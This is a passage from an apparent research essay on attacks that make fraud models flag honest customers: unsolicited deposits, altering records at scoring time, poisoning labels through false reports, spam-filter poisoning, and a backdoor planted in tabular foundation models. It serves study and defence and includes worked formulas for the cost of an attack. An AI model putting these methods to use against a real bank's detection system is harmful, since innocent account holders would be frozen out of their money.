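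This is a large improvement for someone whose salary and rent go through the account. It offers less to a small trader, whose account is full of payments from strangers and would probably fail the living-expenses test. The deadline also depends on the account holder having her documents ready, some of which she may need to get from the police.

### How a mark spreads to other accounts

One bank's suspicion can now reach many other organisations. South Korea launched the ASAP sharing system in October 2025, and banks shared 463,000 records of suspected voice phishing through it in its first nine months. *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*, from Asia Business Daily, reports that these records led to 7,009 account suspensions and stopped about 66 billion won in potential losses. That is roughly 1.5 suspensions per 100 records, which suggests that recipients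 did not treat every record as grounds for a freeze, though some records may have concerned the same account. The figures do not include the number of mistaken suspensions.

Since 4 August 2026, telephone companies, police and cryptocurrency firms can also share account numbers, transaction histories and details of suspicious activity without the customer's consent, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026). The rules include standards for managing and deleting personal data. If a bystander's successful objection at her own bank doesn't also correct the copies of her data held elsewhere, she may have to clear her name several times without knowing where those copies are.

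The freeze-and-refund procedure was also due to extend to cryptocurrency exchanges on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Chakwon (2026). This would combine the two situations described here, because a stranger can send cryptocurrency to an exchange customer as easily as to Justin Sun.

Flags can also spread by calculation, without anyone sharing a record. Suppose a system flags anyone who receives money from a flagged account, and someone pays to dust 600 wallets, which are then flagged. If each wallet's ordinary spending includes payments to five others that aren't yet flagged, with no overlap, the flag reaches 3,000 more wallets. If each of those pays five more, again with no overlap, it reaches another 15,000.

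One way to limit this is to treat a wallet as tainted only by the share of its money that came from the flagged source. A wallet holding $20,000 that receives $190 of dust is then 0.9% tainted. If its owner pays $1,000 to someone who already has $9,000, the recipient's wallet is less than 0.1% tainted, and the share soon becomes negligible. But this method protects people with large balances much better than people with small ones, because the same $190 makes a wallet holding $50 about 79% tainted.

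### What carries over to a learned model

Unlike Aave's rule, a learned model can weigh the link against the rest of the account's data. Suppose an average account starts at −6.2 on the log-odds scale, as in the earlier headphones example, and a link to a reported fraud adds 4.8. The total is −1.4, a fraud probability of about 20%, so a bank with a 10% threshold blocks the account. If ten years of salary payments and steady bills subtract 1.5, the probability drops to about 5% and the account stays open. An unsolicited payment would probably do the most harm to a new customer, who has no such history.

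However, the model learned the weight of 4.8 from past data. Suppose the training data contained 1,000 accounts linked to a reported fraud, and 200 of them belonged to money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts, which gives the 20%. Attackers then pay into 3,000 honest accounts. Now only 200 of 4,000 linked accounts are mules, or 5%, which is below the threshold. The model still estimates 20%, so the bank blocks all 3,000 unless other columns lower the estimate enough. This would continue until engineers retrained the model, and retraining would help only if the bank had recorded those accounts as honest. If it had counted every suspended account as a fraud, the link would look like an even better predictor than before.

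The size of payment needed also depends on what the column holds. If it holds only yes or no, the smallest payment has the full effect. If it holds an amount, the payment has to be large enough to cross a split point, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

Some of this may already apply in South Korea. The Act lets a bank place a temporary hold based on its own internal checks, without a victim's report, and banks must now run detection systems. If such a system uses a learned model with incoming payments among its inputs, an unsolicited deposit could raise the score directly. There is no public evidence that anyone has managed this. The bank must notify the customer of a temporary hold, verify her identity and cancel the hold if it finds the account is not suspicious.

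Banks may also lower their thresholds if they have to cover scam losses. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Measures to Strengthen Anti-vishing Capabilities in Financial Sector* (2025) set out plans to make financial companies compensate scam victims. That would give banks a reason to detect more fraud, but it would also raise the cost of a missed fraud in the threshold formula without changing the cost of a false alarm. The commission did recognise false reports as a problem to prevent.

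### Recording amount, direction and consent

The obvious improvement is to replace the single yes-or-no link with columns that keep more of the facts. Here are two invented accounts that a simple link cannot tell apart:

| Column | Bystander | Money mule |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a reported fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Amount received from that source | $190 | $5,000 |
| Share sent onward within a day | 0% | 96% |
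| Record that the holder asked for the payment | None | None |

Setting a minimum amount is the easiest change, and TRM's customers could already do it. A $200 minimum would have excluded the Tornado Cash dust, but a sender could have met it by sending about $10 more to each wallet. A $1,000 minimum would raise the cost of reaching 600 people to $600,000, but it would do little to stop an extortionist with one target, especially if he is paying with stolen money. Launderers who know the minimum can also split their payments to stay below it. Applying the minimum to the total an account receives from the same source over a month would make splitting less useful.

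Accounting for direction means keeping money received separate from money sent. People usually choose to pay a flagged account, but they may not have chosen to receive money from one. TRM's counterparty category, as the company described it in 2022, covered any address that had "transacted with" a sanctioned one. Splitting the category by direction would help, but a bank cannot ignore incoming money altogether, because a money mule starts by receiving it. Direction is even less informative with a mixer. Someone can deposit from one wallet and withdraw to a new one, and the new wallet will only have received money from the mixer, like the wallet of a celebrity who was sent money unasked.

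How the account holder responds to the payment is more informative. A mule forwards the money, while a bystander may well leave it alone. But a well-meaning bystander might send it straight back, which appears in the data as a quick outgoing payment to a suspicious party. A bank that wants to use this signal should therefore record refunds made through its official procedure in a separate column.

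Consent is the hardest to encode, because neither a bank transfer nor an Ethereum payment normally requires the recipient to accept it. The bank has to infer consent from an invoice, a payment request or earlier dealings with the same sender. Their absence proves little, as the table shows, so the consent column needs at least three values: requested, disowned and unknown. If "unknown" counts as consent, a bystander's account can still be blocked because of a payment she never requested.

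The bank could also let customers report a payment as unsolicited when it arrives. A mule could make the same report, so the bank should give it more weight if the money then stays untouched, and less if the report comes only after a freeze. The simplified Korean review avoids this problem because it doesn't ask about consent. It relies on the size of the deposit and the account's ordinary activity, which the sender of an unsolicited payment would find much harder to change.

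## Altering a record at scoring time so that it is flagged

The sender of the Tornado Cash dust had to change only one column, but an attacker facing a learned model may have to change several and work out which ones matter. Researchers have written plenty of software for this kind of search, but they have nearly always used it to get fraud past the model. Using it to get honest customers flagged takes little more than a change of sign, yet very few experiments on financial data have done so.

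### The attacker's objective

Let x be an honest customer's record and s(x) the score the model gives it, on the log-odds scale. The attacker looks for an altered record x′ that solves

maximise s(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B, x′_j = x_j for every column j he cannot change, and x′ ∈ F.

Here c is the total cost of the changes, B is the attacker's budget, and F is the set of feasible records, those that obey the rules of the data. A feasible payment cannot have a negative amount or a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The attack succeeds once s(x′) reaches the bank's threshold. For evasion, the attacker starts from a fraudulent record and minimizes s(x′) under the same kinds of limit.

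The customer must also still be honest after the change, or the flag is not a false positive. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of changing a loan applicant's job status from employed to unemployed. The edit is tiny, but the lender would probably be right to refuse the loan. More changes can produce false positives in fraud models, because a customer can, for example, receive a stranger's money and still be honest.

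Researchers call an attack targeted if it aims at one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction disappears when a model has only two possible answers, since the only wrong answer for an honest payment is "fraud". The kind of error depends on which records the researchers alter. An experiment that alters only fraudulent records cannot induce a false positive, however many predictions it changes. An experiment that alters both honest and fraudulent records can cause both false positives and missed frauds, and readers can tell how many of each occurred only if the paper counts them separately.

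### A worked example

Suppose a legitimate payment has log-odds of fraud of −3.0, a probability of 4.7%. The bank reviews payments at 20% and blocks them at 50%. It uses logistic regression, a model that multiplies each column by a fixed weight and adds the results. An outsider can raise three columns: the number of people who recently sent the customer money (weight 1.2), failed sign-in attempts on her account (0.9), and small deposits received today (0.6). A fourth column, with a weight of 1.5, holds a risk rating from another of the bank's models, and normally only the bank can change it. The table shows the effect of raising each column by one unit in turn.

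| Column raised by one unit | Log-odds so far | Fraud probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 4.7% | Approved |
| Recent senders | −1.8 | 14% | Approved |
| Failed sign-ins | −0.9 | 29% | Review |
| Small deposits | −0.3 | 43% | Review |
| Bank's internal rating | 1.2 | 77% | Blocked |

Two changes are enough to send the payment to review, but changing all three columns the outsider controls is not enough to block it. To get it blocked, he must also change the fourth column or make larger changes to the other three. If one unit of the first column stands for four senders, a single extra sender adds the missing 0.3 and raises the payment's score to exactly 50%. Denying him access to the most influential column therefore helps only if he cannot change the others further.

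The starting score matters just as much, and the easiest customers to attack are those who already look slightly unusual. The average account in the earlier headphones example started at −6.2. The same three changes would take it to −3.5, a fraud probability of 2.9%, which is too low to be flagged.

### How software finds the changes

In logistic regression, anyone who knows the weights can see which columns to raise. In a neural network the effect of one column depends on the others, so the software computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the score would rise as each column increased. A basic attack step is

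x ← x + α · m ⊙ sign(∇s(x)).

The gradient ∇s(x) gives the direction in which to change each column, and α is the step size. The mask m is 1 for columns the attacker can change and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying column by column, so columns with a 0 don't change. For evasion, the plus becomes a minus. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one such step, while Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling back any column that has moved beyond the permitted distance. Both methods require complete knowledge of the model, called white-box access.

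These steps treat every column as an ordinary number, so they can produce impossible values. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran an attack designed for images on network-traffic records and got values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Projection onto valid records fixes this by replacing each impossible value with a permitted one. For example, a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attack raises the loan to $11,000, projection resets the instalment to $365.36 to match.

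Derived features need more care because an attacker cannot directly set a value such as a 24-hour payment count. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) point out that raising such a count from 5 to 12 means moving other transactions into the window, which also changes every other total that includes them. Their method, developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, alters the raw fields and then recalculates the derived ones. An outsider trying to cause false alarms has the same constraint, and would have to send an account seven transfers to add seven to the number it received today.

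Gradients are of little use against tree models, whose scores stay flat until a value crosses a split point. Query-only attacks don't need gradients, because they submit altered records and observe the model's output. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that improve the attack according to the model's scores, while HopSkipJump uses only the final decision. Someone attacking another person's account would seldom see either the score or the decision. They could practise on an account of their own, where a block would show that the alteration had worked, but they might lose an account each time they succeeded.

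An attacker could also build a substitute model and alter a record until the substitute flags it, hoping the bank's model will too. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), by Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 34 of 36 frauds altered to get past a logistic regression also got past a random forest, which is built from decision trees. Both models were trained on the same public dataset, though, and an outsider would not have the bank's records to train on. The test also covered only missed fraud, so it shows that alterations can carry over between models, but not that those causing false alarms would.

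### What FraudBench counted

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it matters at what stage the software enforces the rules of the data. It runs the same attack on the same neural networks under four protocols. Protocol A ignores the rules. Protocol B discards the invalid records from A's output. Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step, and C2 also applies a mask that freezes columns the attacker could not plausibly change. The attack could move each column by at most 0.1, which for a numeric column is a tenth of a standard deviation.

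The benchmark uses four public datasets: European card payments, online payments released for a competition (IEEE-CIS), loans from the US lender Lending Club, and card payments simulated by a program called Sparkov. The last three columns of the table show how many records were still valid after the attack and had changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Fraud or default | A and B | C1 | C2 |
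|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cards | 0.17% | 0.0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

(The European card data has only anonymised columns with no rules to enforce, so C1 and C2 do not apply.)

On the Lending Club data, a search with the validity rules built in found more than 2,800 valid attacks. A lender that instead generated attacks first and filtered out the invalid ones afterwards would find about four, and might conclude that its model was safe.

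Freezing columns increased the count of valid flips on Lending Club because a larger share of the flips were valid. Under C1 only 73% were, because the repair step enforced the instalment formula but not other rules. Dividing 2,071 by 0.732 gives about 2,830 flips in all, almost the same as under C2. The mask therefore barely affected how often the attack worked, but it kept the software from changing columns where it had been breaking rules. On IEEE-CIS the mask did weaken the attack, cutting total flips from roughly 200 to about four, presumably because the network relied mostly on columns that a payer can't control.

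None of these counts can be read as induced false positives, because Zeng and colleagues count a flip whenever the prediction changes and do not report its direction. The attack takes each record's true label as an input, so it probably pushed the scores of frauds down and those of honest records up. If the attack ran on the whole Lending Club test set, the published sizes imply that it altered about 21,500 repaid loans and 5,400 defaults. The 2,832 flips could then be 13% of the repaid loans, 53% of the defaults, or any mixture of the two.

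The benchmark's main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), doesn't show whose scores the attack changed either. PR-AUC is high when the model ranks frauds above honest records. On Lending Club, the attack cut it from 0.308 to 0.105, about as low as it can go when a fifth of the records are defaults. The ranking was almost exactly reversed, which could happen because the defaulters' scores fell, the honest borrowers' scores rose, or both.

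The results may not carry over to sabotage for two further reasons. The masks fit a borrower or payer changing his own record, as in Kireev and colleagues' home-loan experiments, rather than a stranger changing it. The small budget also appears to rule out any change of category. A dataset typically stores card type as one column per type, with a 1 for the right type and 0 elsewhere. If no column can move by more than 0.1, the right type stays at 0.9 or above, and the repair step always restores it. Signing in to someone's account from an unfamiliar type of device is a change of category, so FraudBench probably did not test anything like it.

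Tree models held up better than other models in some tests but not in others. Square Attack changed 290 of XGBoost's predictions on Lending Club, against 2,797 for the neural network. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranked last of three models under Protocol A and first under Protocol B. On the European card data, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, although the two attacks may have had different limits on the size of a change. These results don't separate changes that got a record flagged from changes that got it cleared, either.

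### Falling precision without new false alarms

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the same European card data and used FGSM to alter only the frauds that it had correctly flagged. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, and precision from 0.17 to 0.11. Precision fell because the model caught fewer frauds, though a reader could easily mistake the drop for a rise in false alarms.

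The dataset has 284,807 payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and the test portion is a fifth of it, with about 98 frauds. A recall of 0.92 means the model caught 90 of them. If those 90 made up 17% of all flagged payments, the model flagged about 529 in total, 439 of them honest. After the attack it caught 55 frauds. With the same 439 false alarms, precision becomes

55 / (55 + 439) = 0.11,

which matches the published figure. Honest customers were no worse off. The attack removed true alarms from the flagged group, so false alarms became a larger share of it. A bank that monitors only precision could misread an evasion campaign as sabotage, and a count of honest payments flagged would tell the two apart.

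The changes were also far larger than FraudBench's. The attack moved each of the 28 anonymised columns by 2.2 units, and larger shifts did not lower recall further. Since each of those columns is a mathematical combination of original fields, nobody can say what real payment would produce the altered values.

A lending study shows even more clearly that evasion experiments can leave the false alarm rate unchanged. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used Lending Club loans and let the attack change six columns that an applicant might misreport, including income, debts, postcode and the purpose of the loan. The gradient attacks altered only defaulters' records, pushing the model towards predicting that they would repay. With logistic regression, the share of defaulters caught fell from 75.8% to 65.0%, while the share of good borrowers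 correctly passed stayed at 83.9%.

### Experiments in which honest records changed too

Baviskar attacked a small neural network with untargeted FGSM and PGD, mainly using loan-default data. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher score than a random good borrower. It fell from 0.735 to 0.658 under PGD, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.3%. An untargeted attack on good borrowers should push their scores up, so some of the new mistakes were probably false alarms, but Baviskar does not count them separately.

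Another of Baviskar's results suggests false alarms but does not prove them. When the model was attacked, the borrowers with the highest risk scores defaulted less often than it predicted. This could happen if good borrowers had moved into the high-risk group, or equally if defaulters had moved out of it. Baviskar also reports more missed defaults among risky accounts, which fits the second explanation. The paper is unreviewed and has a single author, so its figures need some caution.

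Niewzwaag and colleagues directly measured the false positives caused by altered data, though their alterations were random. They corrupted a tenth of the values in the changeable columns, setting numbers to their minimum or maximum and swapping categories. With logistic regression, the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged rose from 16.1% to 19.4%, or roughly 1,600 extra false alarms in a test set of about 50,000 good borrowers. Someone choosing each change to raise the score would presumably cause more false alarms with the same number of edits.

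No fraud-detection study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report separately how often a deliberate attack changes a model's classification from honest to fraud. Two studies on detecting computer network attacks, a related field, do publish comparable figures. Both use boosted-tree models much like those used in fraud detection.

Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, worked out which value ranges were typical of each class and used them to alter 8,853 traffic records. The model had first classed 5,795 of these records as normal, and 777 of them (13.4%) changed to "attack". Of the 3,058 first classed as attacks, 2,044 (66.8%) changed to "normal".

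Silva and colleagues ran a much smaller test, using a query-only method that enforced the data rules after the search had finished. It changed 14 of 263 records classed as benign to attacks (5.3%), and 59 of 737 classed as attacks to benign (8.0%). Overall, 94 predictions changed (9.4%), so false alarms were only about one in seven of the flips, compared with more than one in four in Jemaa and colleagues' data. These shares differ enough that it is better not to guess how FraudBench's flips divide.

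In both studies it was harder to make harmless traffic look malicious than the reverse. But honest payments vastly outnumber frauds, so even a lower success rate can produce more false alarms than missed frauds. If Jemaa and colleagues' rates applied to the bank in the running example and someone could alter all of its million daily payments, the bank would miss about 1,300 more frauds and gain about 134,000 false alarms each day. These numbers are only an illustration, because no outsider could realistically alter every payment and the rates come from network traffic, not payment data.

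### Training on altered records

The standard defense against these attacks is adversarial training. Engineers generate altered records, label them with their true class, and add them to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly.

Feedzai's 2023 version is useful history because it used real payment data on a large scale, about 34 million online card transactions. It assigned each type of alteration a cost from 0 to 100, based on interviews with fraud experts: 3 for disguising the network, 4 for faking a location, up to 26 for changing the amount, and 49 for switching to a completely different stolen card. The software altered a share of the frauds in the training set in ways that lowered their scores, then updated the model with the results. It repeated this cycle until performance stopped improving.

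According to Melo and colleagues, this prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks and kept the model from falling to random guessing under the most aggressive ones. It also lowered performance by 4% to 7% on unaltered data. These results concern missed fraud. The researchers measured how well the model caught fraud while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest payments, so the results don't show whether an attacker could make the model flag more of them.

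FraudBench found that adversarial training raised the PR-AUC of the attacked neural network on three of four datasets. Under Protocol C2, it rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. On the European card data, under Protocol A, it fell from 0.598 to 0.580, well within the variation between runs. Adversarial training was the best defence tested for the neural network on the three datasets with rules, while clipping extreme values before scoring brought no reliable benefit. PR-AUC reflects the ranking of both classes, so the gains may include some protection for honest records, but there is no way to tell how much.

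Adversarial training helped less than Baviskar suggests. It raised AUROC under attack from 0.658 to 0.666, but it also raised AUROC on unaltered data from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack lowered AUROC by 0.077 both before and after training. By this measure, the new model was slightly better overall but no more resistant to the attack, although its predicted probabilities under attack were much closer to actual default rates.

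### Whether training against evasion protects honest customers

Training a model against evasion could in theory help or hurt its resistance to false-alarm attacks, depending on who can change which column. The training makes the model rely less on columns that thieves can manipulate. An outsider who wants to cause false alarms can also change some of those columns, such as frequency counts, so giving them less weight weakens both attacks.

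The model then relies more on columns that thieves cannot change in their favour, such as a link to a reported fraud, which a money mule cannot erase. Training against evasion could therefore make the South Korean type of attack easier. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

Niewzwaag and colleagues randomly corrupted records, which provides some indirect evidence. The table shows the percentage of good borrowers wrongly flagged on clean records and on corrupted ones.

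| Model | Ordinary training | Trained against FGSM | Trained on random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.1 → 19.4 | 14.0 → 17.0 | 15.8 → 18.9 |
| Neural network | 17.5 → 20.5 | 11.2 → 14.4 | 16.6 → 18.6 |
| Transformer (a larger neural design) | 16.0 → 19.2 | 11.4 → 14.7 | 13.9 → 16.0 |

Corrupting the records raised the false alarm rate by about three percentage points, whether or not the model had been trained against FGSM. The models trained against FGSM flagged fewer good borrowers before corruption, but they also missed more defaulters, and a bank would get the same effect by raising its threshold. Training on corrupted records from both classes cut the increase to about two points in the two neural models but made almost no difference to logistic regression.

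One result suggests that altering only defaulters' records during training could also backfire. After training against FGSM, the transformer caught 68.4% of unaltered defaulters and 94.4% of those altered to look creditworthy. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the changeable columns by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. But every shifted record in the training data belonged to a defaulter, so the model had no examples of honest applicants with the same shift. If an outsider could make that shift in an honest applicant's record, the model might well flag her because of it. The researchers did not alter good borrowers' records in this way, so how often this would happen is unknown. The effect depends on the attack leaving a regular trace. When the researchers trained the transformer against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change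 to each record, it caught 72.2% of unaltered defaulters and 70.7% of altered ones.

The natural remedy is to train the model on altered honest records too, labelled "honest". In the worked example, suppose this halved the weights on the three columns the outsider controls and left the starting score alone. His changes would then add 1.35 instead of 2.7, giving a fraud probability of 16%, and the payment would go through without a review. But the score of a real fraud that stands out through the same three columns would also fall by 1.35. If its log-odds had been 0.5 (a probability of 62%), they would fall to −0.85 (30%), and the bank would review the payment instead of blocking it. Researchers could use existing attack software to measure how much fraud detection a bank would have to give up for this protection, provided they altered honest records and counted the false alarms separately.

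## Corrupting training data and labels so that honest customers look fraudulent

Adding honest records to a model's training data protects customers only if those records are labeled correctly. Many of a bank's fraud labels come from people outside the bank, such as cardholders who report payments, and some of them may be lying. An attacker who corrupts labels doesn't need to touch his victim's payments. Once the bank retrains its model on the corrupted labels, the model may flag honest customers without further effort from him.

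### How a false report becomes a later false alarm

Suppose the bank approves the $180 headphones purchase. The payment has no label at first, and a bank will typically treat it as honest if nobody complains within a set period. The simplest way for it to get a fraud label is a false report, in which a cardholder claims that somebody else made a purchase he made himself. The bank then finds the matching payment and marks it as fraud. BBVA matches by card, date and amount, so it could label the wrong payment if the same card had two $180 purchases in one day.

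A disputed charge can have the same effect even if the customer never mentions fraud. She might say that the headphones never arrived, or that the shop charged her twice. If the bank labels every payment it later refunds as fraud, complaints like these produce fraud labels.

Reviewers also create labels. When the model sends an honest payment to an analyst who wrongly confirms it as fraud, the false label enters the training data looking like the result of a careful human check.

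An attacker can also insert transactions of his own. He might use stolen cards at one shop to buy what its regular customers buy, at the hours they usually buy it. These payments are fraudulent, so their labels are correct, but a model trained on them learns to associate the shop's ordinary purchases with fraud.

At the next retraining, the software builds new trees from several months of labelled records. If payments with certain characteristics have unusually many fraud labels, the trees tend to raise the score of every payment with those characteristics, including new payments from customers who had nothing to do with the false reports.

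### Twenty labels at one shop

Suppose that over three months the headphone shop received 200 payments from phones the bank had first seen less than a week before the payment, and four were fraudulent, or 2%. Someone then gets 20 of the honest payments labelled as fraud. The training data now shows 24 frauds in 200 payments, or 12%, which moves the group's log-odds of fraud from −3.9 to −2.0. A bank that blocks payments with an estimated fraud risk of 10% or more will turn away everyone who buys from this shop on a new phone, unless other columns in the data lower the estimate. Of every 100 customers it turns away, 98 will be honest.

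Let N be the number of payments in a group, f the number of real frauds and t the bank's threshold. To push the group over the threshold by relabelling honest payments, the attacker needs

m ≥ tN − f

false labels, which is 16 here. If he has to make purchases himself and then dispute them, each one adds a payment as well as a fraud label, so he needs

m ≥ (tN − f) / (1 − t),

or 18. At $180 each, 18 purchases cost $3,240, but a successful dispute returns the money. The bank's total number of payments appears in neither formula.

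The damage can then grow, because a customer whose payment the bank has blocked has little chance to show it was honest. Suppose the next three months bring another 200 such payments, four of them fraudulent, and the bank counts every uncontested block as a confirmed fraud. If 30% of the 196 honest customers don't contest the block, the bank records 59 false fraud labels and four true ones. The group's apparent fraud rate rises to about 31%, although the attacker has done nothing since the first round.

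### Spam filters that learned to block legitimate mail

The clearest early demonstration of poisoning a model to cause false positives comes from spam filtering rather than fraud detection. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter that learns from messages marked as spam or legitimate, and reports direct measurements of the false positives they caused.

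Their attacker can only send emails. The recipient correctly marks these as spam, so no label is ever false. The trick is in the words the emails contain. For each word w, SpamBayes computes a spam score

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)],

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. The filter then smooths these scores slightly and combines the most telling ones into a message score between 0 and 1. It treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

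In a mailbox with 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that appears in 100 legitimate messages and five spam ones has a spam score of about 0.05, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. After 101 attack emails containing the word, its score is 0.51, which is almost no evidence either way. The same attack moves a rarer word, found in ten legitimate messages and no spam, from 0 to 0.91. Rare words move most because the filter has little other evidence about them, and a small group of customers is exposed for the same reason.

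In the indiscriminate version, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack, every attack email contains tens of thousands of words. One variant used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of online discussions. The second worked better because it included slang and misspellings that people use. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, it made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail but only slightly affected how it classified spam. However, the attack emails were so long that at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

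An attacker uses the targeted version, or focused attack, to stop one expected message from arriving. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer to miss competitors' bids. He sends the customer spam containing the competitors' names, products and employees, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The test used 20 target messages and a mailbox of 5,000. With 300 attack emails (6% of the mailbox, though the paper's text gives 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the target's classification 60% of the time. With 100 emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

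The dictionary attack has no close counterpart in payments. One email can contain nearly every word in the language, but a payment has one amount, one shop and one device, so a single false record cannot resemble everybody's purchases. The focused attack carries over better, because an attacker can choose purchases that look like those of one shop's customers. SpamBayes scores each word separately, while a decision tree can combine a shop with a new phone and an hour of the day. That may let an attacker target customers more narrowly, but he has to get the combination right.

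Nelson and colleagues attribute a similar attack in network security to Chung and Mok. It targeted Autograph, a system that monitors suspicious computers and writes blocking rules based on the traffic they send. The attacker first gets a computer marked as suspicious, then uses it to send traffic that resembles legitimate traffic, so Autograph writes rules that block legitimate users. A thief who used a card known to be stolen to imitate honest shoppers would be doing much the same thing.

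### A poisoning attack that made bank transfers easier to steal

Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), tested poisoning on bank data at the Politecnico di Milano. Their attacker wants money, so they measured missed fraud, and their results don't directly show how poisoning could induce false positives. The study is still the best evidence on how few records an attacker may need to poison at a bank.

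The attacker controls the victims' online banking, for instance through malware, and watches their past transfers. He drafts a fraudulent transfer whose amount and time fit a victim's habits, and tests it on an "Oracle", his own fraud model trained on other data. If the Oracle flags the transfer, he lowers the amount and tests it again. Once it passes, he submits it to the bank. If the bank's model also passes it, the transfer enters the training data with the label "legitimate". He waits for the bank to retrain its model, then tries a larger amount. If the bank flags even one transfer, that victim is protected from then on.

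Paladini and colleagues used 470,950 real transfers from an Italian bank and added frauds, nearly all synthetic, until they made up about 1% of the total. They simulated two months of attacks on 30 customers and tested them against six kinds of fraud model. The attacker knew nothing about the bank's model in one scenario, and knew its features and retraining schedule in another. In these two scenarios he stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, and the bank eventually caught him on 53% to 91% of the victims' accounts. Knowing the features didn't consistently help him. When he had complete knowledge of the model, he was never caught, and he stole up to €1,029,231 when the bank used a simple linear model and €468,046 when it used XGBoost.

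He did it with about 55 to 200 successful fraudulent transfers, roughly 0.01% to 0.04% of the dataset.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from retraining. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial overall difference between banks that retrained weekly and those that retrained every two weeks. Each successful fraud also became part of the victim's payment history, which the bank compares with the next transfer, so a larger fraud would look more normal even if the model were never retrained.

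Their countermeasure, a form of adversarial training, matters to honest customers because it trains the model on altered legitimate transfers labelled as fraud. The bank picks legitimate transfers at random and changes details such as the recipient's account and the internet address, but not the amount or time. If its current model would still pass an altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud and puts it in the training data in place of the original. In the scenarios with limited knowledge, this cut the stolen amount by up to 100%, although one of the six models, a combination of a random forest and an anomaly detector, sometimes did worse with it.

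The countermeasure also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The undefended models wrongly flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of honest transfers. From a starting rate of 5%, those increases would add 0.7 to 4 false alarms per 100 honest transfers. False positives rise because the method trains the model to treat an ordinary amount sent at an ordinary time from an unfamiliar connection as fraud, and a transfer from an honest customer's new phone may look the same.

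### How many records are enough

Lunghi and colleagues ran no experiment to support their claim that poisoning a production system takes too many transactions. The Milan results weaken the claim, since a few dozen transfers accompanied large thefts. They don't refute it, because the dataset covered about five months and contained fewer transfers than the bank in the running example handles in a day.

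For false alarms, the argument holds when an attack targets everyone, but not when it targets a small group. Raising the fraud rate to 10% across a full day of the example bank's business, with 1,000,000 payments and 2,000 frauds, takes 98,000 false labels by the formula above, which no outsider could plausibly arrange. Doing the same for the 200 new-phone purchases takes only 16. If the training data covers 90 days, with 90 million payments and 180,000 frauds, 20 false labels are about 0.01% of the fraud labels and a far smaller share of the payments.

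Paladini and colleagues also object that the bank assigns the labels and the attacker cannot influence them. That is reasonable for a thief who wants his transfers labelled as legitimate, since he can only hope that nobody notices them, but someone who wants a "fraud" label can report fraud.

The attacker's main obstacle is probably that he doesn't know which columns separate his target from other customers. He has to guess, and his false records need to share the target's values in those columns. If he reports purchases from an old phone, the new-phone group stays at 2%. He also has to wait weeks or months for the bank to retrain, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

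### Models that read labelled examples when they predict

Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, can use new labels without retraining. They are among the pretrained models that did well in some of the earlier comparisons with trees, and they have already learned how to learn from tables. The user gives the model a new row and a set of labelled rows, called the context, and it predicts the new row's label. A false label can therefore affect decisions as soon as its row enters the context.

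Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network-traffic data. Their results concern missed attacks in a field related to fraud detection. In the strongest test they planted a backdoor, a distinctive pattern that the model learns to associate with one label. They set certain columns to an extreme value in ten of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows benign. Malicious traffic with the same pattern then passed as benign 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. With 20% of the context poisoned, both models still classified more than 99.8% of ordinary traffic correctly, so a check on overall accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning.

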